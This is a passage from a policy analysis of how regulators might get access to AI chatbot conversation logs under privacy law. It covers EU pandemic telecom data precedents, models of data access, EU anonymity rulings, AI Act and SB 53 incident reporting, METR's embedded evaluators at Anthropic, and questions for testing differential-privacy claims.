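A regulator looking into the Tumbler Ridge shooting would want to know what the suspect wrote, which OpenAI employees read it and why the company decided not to call the police. Statistics can't supply any of this, and strong differential privacy is designed to prevent that. A court order can cover one account over a stated period without exposing anyone else's conversations. It should also cover the chatbot's replies, since a prompt can read quite differently without them.

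### Europe's request to phone companies

European authorities faced a similar choice early in the pandemic and asked for statistics. In March 2020 Thierry Breton, the EU's commissioner for the internal market, held a conference call with the major phone operators. He said their data would help officials judge whether confinement was slowing the virus, according to Telecompaper's *EU privacy regulators back plan to use telecom data to track coronavirus* (2020). Agence Europe's *Covid-19 Commission proposes to involve telecommunications operators* reports that Deutsche Telekom, Telekom Austria and three companies in Belgium had already begun sharing data with their national health authorities, and that Vodafone had made an aggregated map of movements in Lombardy for the Italian authorities.

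Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's own institutions, said the Commission's plan did not break data protection law. But he warned that "effective anonymisation requires more than simply removing obvious identifiers", as the US privacy group EPIC reported in *European Commission Seeks Anonymized Location Data, Citing Coronavirus* (2020). He asked the Commission to define the dataset it wanted and to be open with the public about it. He also wanted controlled access, a ban on further use by contractors, and deletion of the data after the emergency, according to a summary of his letter in Valverde's *EDPS answer to the use of personal Data in COVID emergency*.

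The EDPB's *Guidelines 04/2020 on the use of location data and contact tracing tools* (2020) explain that phone operators could give location data to the authorities only after anonymising it or, for some kinds of data, with the user's consent. Countries could pass laws with exceptions for public security, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *EU planning coordinated use of telecoms data to monitor spread of coronavirus*.

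The EDPB, citing *Unique in the Crowd* and the membership attacks by Pyrgelis and colleagues, said that nobody can fully anonymise one person's movements over a long period. It said this may be true even of a record of only the places where the person stayed for some time, and gave the same warning about poorly aggregated data. It encouraged companies to publish their methods. In April, The Wall Street Journal (2020) reported that the EU would also recommend ways for public authorities to test those methods.

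The EDPB's guidelines dealt separately with contact tracing, which has to reach particular people. The EDPB wanted this done through voluntary apps that record who was near whom, but not where. An AI regulator could likewise keep requests for statistics separate from investigations of individual users, so that a request for statistics doesn't give it access to individual conversations.

### Four ways to give access

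In December 2018, more than a year before the pandemic, *On the privacy-conscientious use of mobile phone data* described four ways a phone company could let outsiders learn from its records.

| Model | What outsiders get | Main threat in the paper | Closest use for AI logs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limited release | An altered copy of individual records | Re-identification with outside information | A sample of prompts with names removed |
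| Prepared indicators | Figures the company has already calculated | Harm to a group that the figures describe | Monthly rates of flagged accounts |
| Remote access | A supervised connection to records that stay with the company | An analyst who looks for one person | An inspector who reads a sample of flags |
| Questions and answers | The answer to each approved question | A break-in at the company's server | A regulator's own counts |

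In a limited release, the phone company might take data from a sample of users, replace their codes from time to time, and make places and times slightly less exact. It then gives a copy of this data to outsiders under contract. It can usually do this only once, so it has to anticipate every future use, and it has no technical control over the copy afterwards. The paper recommends this model for exploratory work by a small or medium-sized group of moderately trusted recipients.

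Prompts are a poor fit for limited release. A company can obscure a phone's location by shifting it to a neighbouring antenna, but it has no comparable way to obscure a sentence about a custody hearing. Removing names also did little to stop the AI agents that Wen and Li tested from re-identifying people.

Prepared indicators work well for established measures that anyone may see, such as the maps of population flows that the Flowminder Foundation published during the Ebola epidemic. But even accurate figures can harm a group. If a developer reports that accounts writing in a certain language produce an unusually high number of fraud flags, banks might distrust everyone who speaks it, even though the classifier may just perform poorly on that language. Differential privacy doesn't prevent this, because the figure describes the group and would be much the same without any one member.

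With remote access, analysts work on the records inside the company's secure system, and only totals leave. In France, a centre called CASD provides this kind of access to health data. Researchers log in with special hardware, and everything they take out is checked manually. TELUS's arrangement with the Canadian health agency was similar. Mass theft is unlikely under such supervision, but an analyst could still look up one person, and prompts make that easier because they may contain the person's name. Remote access therefore suits a few inspectors better than a large research team.

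In the question-and-answer model, an outsider submits code, and the company runs it on its records and returns a number. The system can check the code, add noise and log every question. This model best suits a regulator that wants its own counts. Google's Recorder system works similarly and uses sealed hardware to enforce the rules.

Privacy losses add up across all the regulators who ask questions, though. If five regulators each ask 20 questions at an ε of 0.1, a user who counts towards every answer has a total privacy loss of ε = 100 × 0.1 = 10. Someone has to track a single privacy budget for all five.

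### When EU law treats data as anonymous

A regulator that receives coded conversations may or may not be holding personal data. The leading case, *EDPS v SRB*, concerned the Single Resolution Board, the EU body that deals with failing banks. After putting the Spanish bank Banco Popular into resolution in 2017, the board collected comments from shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte. Stalla-Bourdillon's *Between nuance and caution* explains that each comment carried a random 33-character code, which Deloitte had no means of linking to a name. Some of the people affected complained that the board hadn't told them it was sharing their comments.

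On 4 September 2025, the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data might not be personal for a recipient with no reasonable way to identify anyone, according to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data*. But the Single Resolution Board still had to tell commenters who would receive their comments, because the comments were personal data for the board when it collected them. By the same reasoning, a developer that plans to share coded conversations with an outside researcher has to tell its users, even if the researcher could never identify them.

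The EDPB's 2026 draft guidelines treat data as still personal when the recipient is working on the developer's behalf, because the developer can identify the users. If the law gives someone a way to obtain the missing information, the draft also counts this as a means they are reasonably likely to use. A coded log is therefore probably personal data for any regulator that can order the developer to name the account holders.

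The draft sets out three tests, which check a dataset for unique records, links to other data, and meaningful inferences about a particular person. A dataset that passes all three is anonymous, while one that fails any of them needs further analysis. The chance of identifying any person in the dataset must be insignificant, though it need not be zero.

Companies can generally assume that people will obey the law unless there is evidence that they won't, but they can't rely on a contract in the same way. SCL's *Cracking the Anonymisation Test* describes a separate joint draft from the EDPB and the Commission, which treats technical changes to the data as indispensable and contracts as a supplement. A developer's terms of service are a contract, so a ban on fake accounts in those terms would be a weak reason to dismiss the risk that an attacker will plant conversations.

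The definition of personal data could still change. The Commission proposed narrowing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. In February, EDPB and EDPS (2026) urged lawmakers to reject the change. On 21 October, the member states agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymised data, as White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The existing definition still applies because Parliament has yet to settle its position, which it expects to do in February 2027, according to KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026).

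### What developers have to report

None of the main AI laws requires developers to hand over prompts routinely. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models that pose a systemic risk, which in practice means the most capable ones. Their developers must track serious incidents, such as deaths or disruption to critical infrastructure, and report relevant information about them to the EU's AI Office without undue delay.

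The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines, including two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to someone's health. The code also calls for an analysis of the cause, including the model's outputs and the inputs that led to them. A developer could describe these without attaching a transcript, but the description might still reveal much of what the user wrote. For everyday monitoring, the code lists privacy-preserving logging as one possible method.

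Two other powers in the Act could give regulators access to actual prompts. Article 91 lets the Commission demand information it needs to check a developer's compliance, which might include stored conversations if it could justify the request. Article 21 requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to give authorities access to automatically generated logs on a reasoned request. Those logs could contain prompts, depending on the system, but an ordinary chatbot usually isn't classed as high-risk. Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a deal in May to revise the timetable for high-risk systems, and the later deadlines have been law since July.

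Under Article 92, the Commission can also evaluate a general-purpose model through its programming interface or source code. This lets it test safeguards without seeing any user's data.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires less detail. A frontier model developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The report gives the date, why the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the developer was using the model internally.

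Few cases of misuse would qualify, because the law's definition of catastrophic risk requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The Tumbler Ridge shooting would have fallen below that threshold. From 2027 the office must publish an annual report with anonymised, aggregated information about incidents. If there are only two or three incidents in a year, aggregation will hide very little about them.

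For the text of a particular conversation, authorities therefore still depend mainly on warrants, subpoenas and other court orders.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic

Outside evaluators can also examine a developer's records without taking them away. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had received access similar to an employee's. The company said it couldn't publish some safety-relevant material because it would help malicious actors or was commercially sensitive, so it wanted evaluators to see the material and publish their conclusions. Six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions but can require them to redact certain sensitive findings.

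An earlier review shows what this kind of access can add. In August Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In a private version of the report, which METR read, Anthropic said it seemed plausible that the overall speedup was greater than 2. Brinsa writes in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. Readers learned that the public version was too reassuring, but most of the evidence stayed private.

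In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place inside banks. Gyges replies that METR has too few staff and close social ties to the company, and that Anthropic can withdraw its access at any time. The last objection is the most serious for a regulator, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisors.

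METR's published work concerns the risks of Anthropic's models, and those risks seldom depend on what a particular user wrote. But an embedded inspector could also read a random sample of flagged conversations and report how many involved actual misuse. The inspector would be one more person who can read users' prompts, so the developer would have to log that access like any employee's. If the regulator plans to rely on the results, the law should guarantee the inspector's access.

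### What to ask when a company says its data are anonymous

*Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs* (Ganesh, More and colleagues, 2026) examined 31 research papers on protecting prompts and found that more than half didn't discuss any limitations or cases in which the method fails. A regulator therefore has to ask how a claimed privacy protection might fail.

| Question | A useful answer | An answer that needs a follow-up |
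|---|---|---|
| What does the guarantee cover? | Everything one person contributed in a year | One conversation |
| What is the total ε? | The sum over every release from the same data | The ε of a single count |
| Who is the assumed attacker? | Someone who knows the target and controls many accounts | A member of the public who reads the report |
| Who tested it, and how? | Outsiders who could plant conversations before the software ran | A team that saw only the finished report |

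The first two questions need to be asked together. Suppose a developer says it publishes weekly figures "with an ε of 0.1". If that ε covers one conversation, a person who has ten conversations a week has a total ε of 52 over a year, which gives almost no protection. If it covers everything a person does in a week, the yearly total is 5.2, and an attacker who starts at even odds can become up to 99.5% sure. If it covers the whole year, the same attacker can become at most 52.5% sure.

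The regulator should compare δ with the number of users. A procedure that published each person's entire record with probability 0.00001 would satisfy a guarantee with δ = 0.00001. Among 10 million users, it would expose about 100.

Some systems, like Clio, have no ε. For these, the regulator can ask what stops one person's conversation from changing the published text, and whether anyone has compared the results with and without that conversation.

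The question about testing needs a detailed answer, because a test shows only whether the attacks the testers were able to try would work. For example, the Imperial College audit of Anthropic's summaries provides little evidence about attacks that use planted conversations, because the team could not plant any. The EDPB's draft advises companies to keep records of how they tested their anonymisation and to repeat the assessment as techniques improve. A regulator can ask for those records, which should show what the testers tried and when they last tried it.
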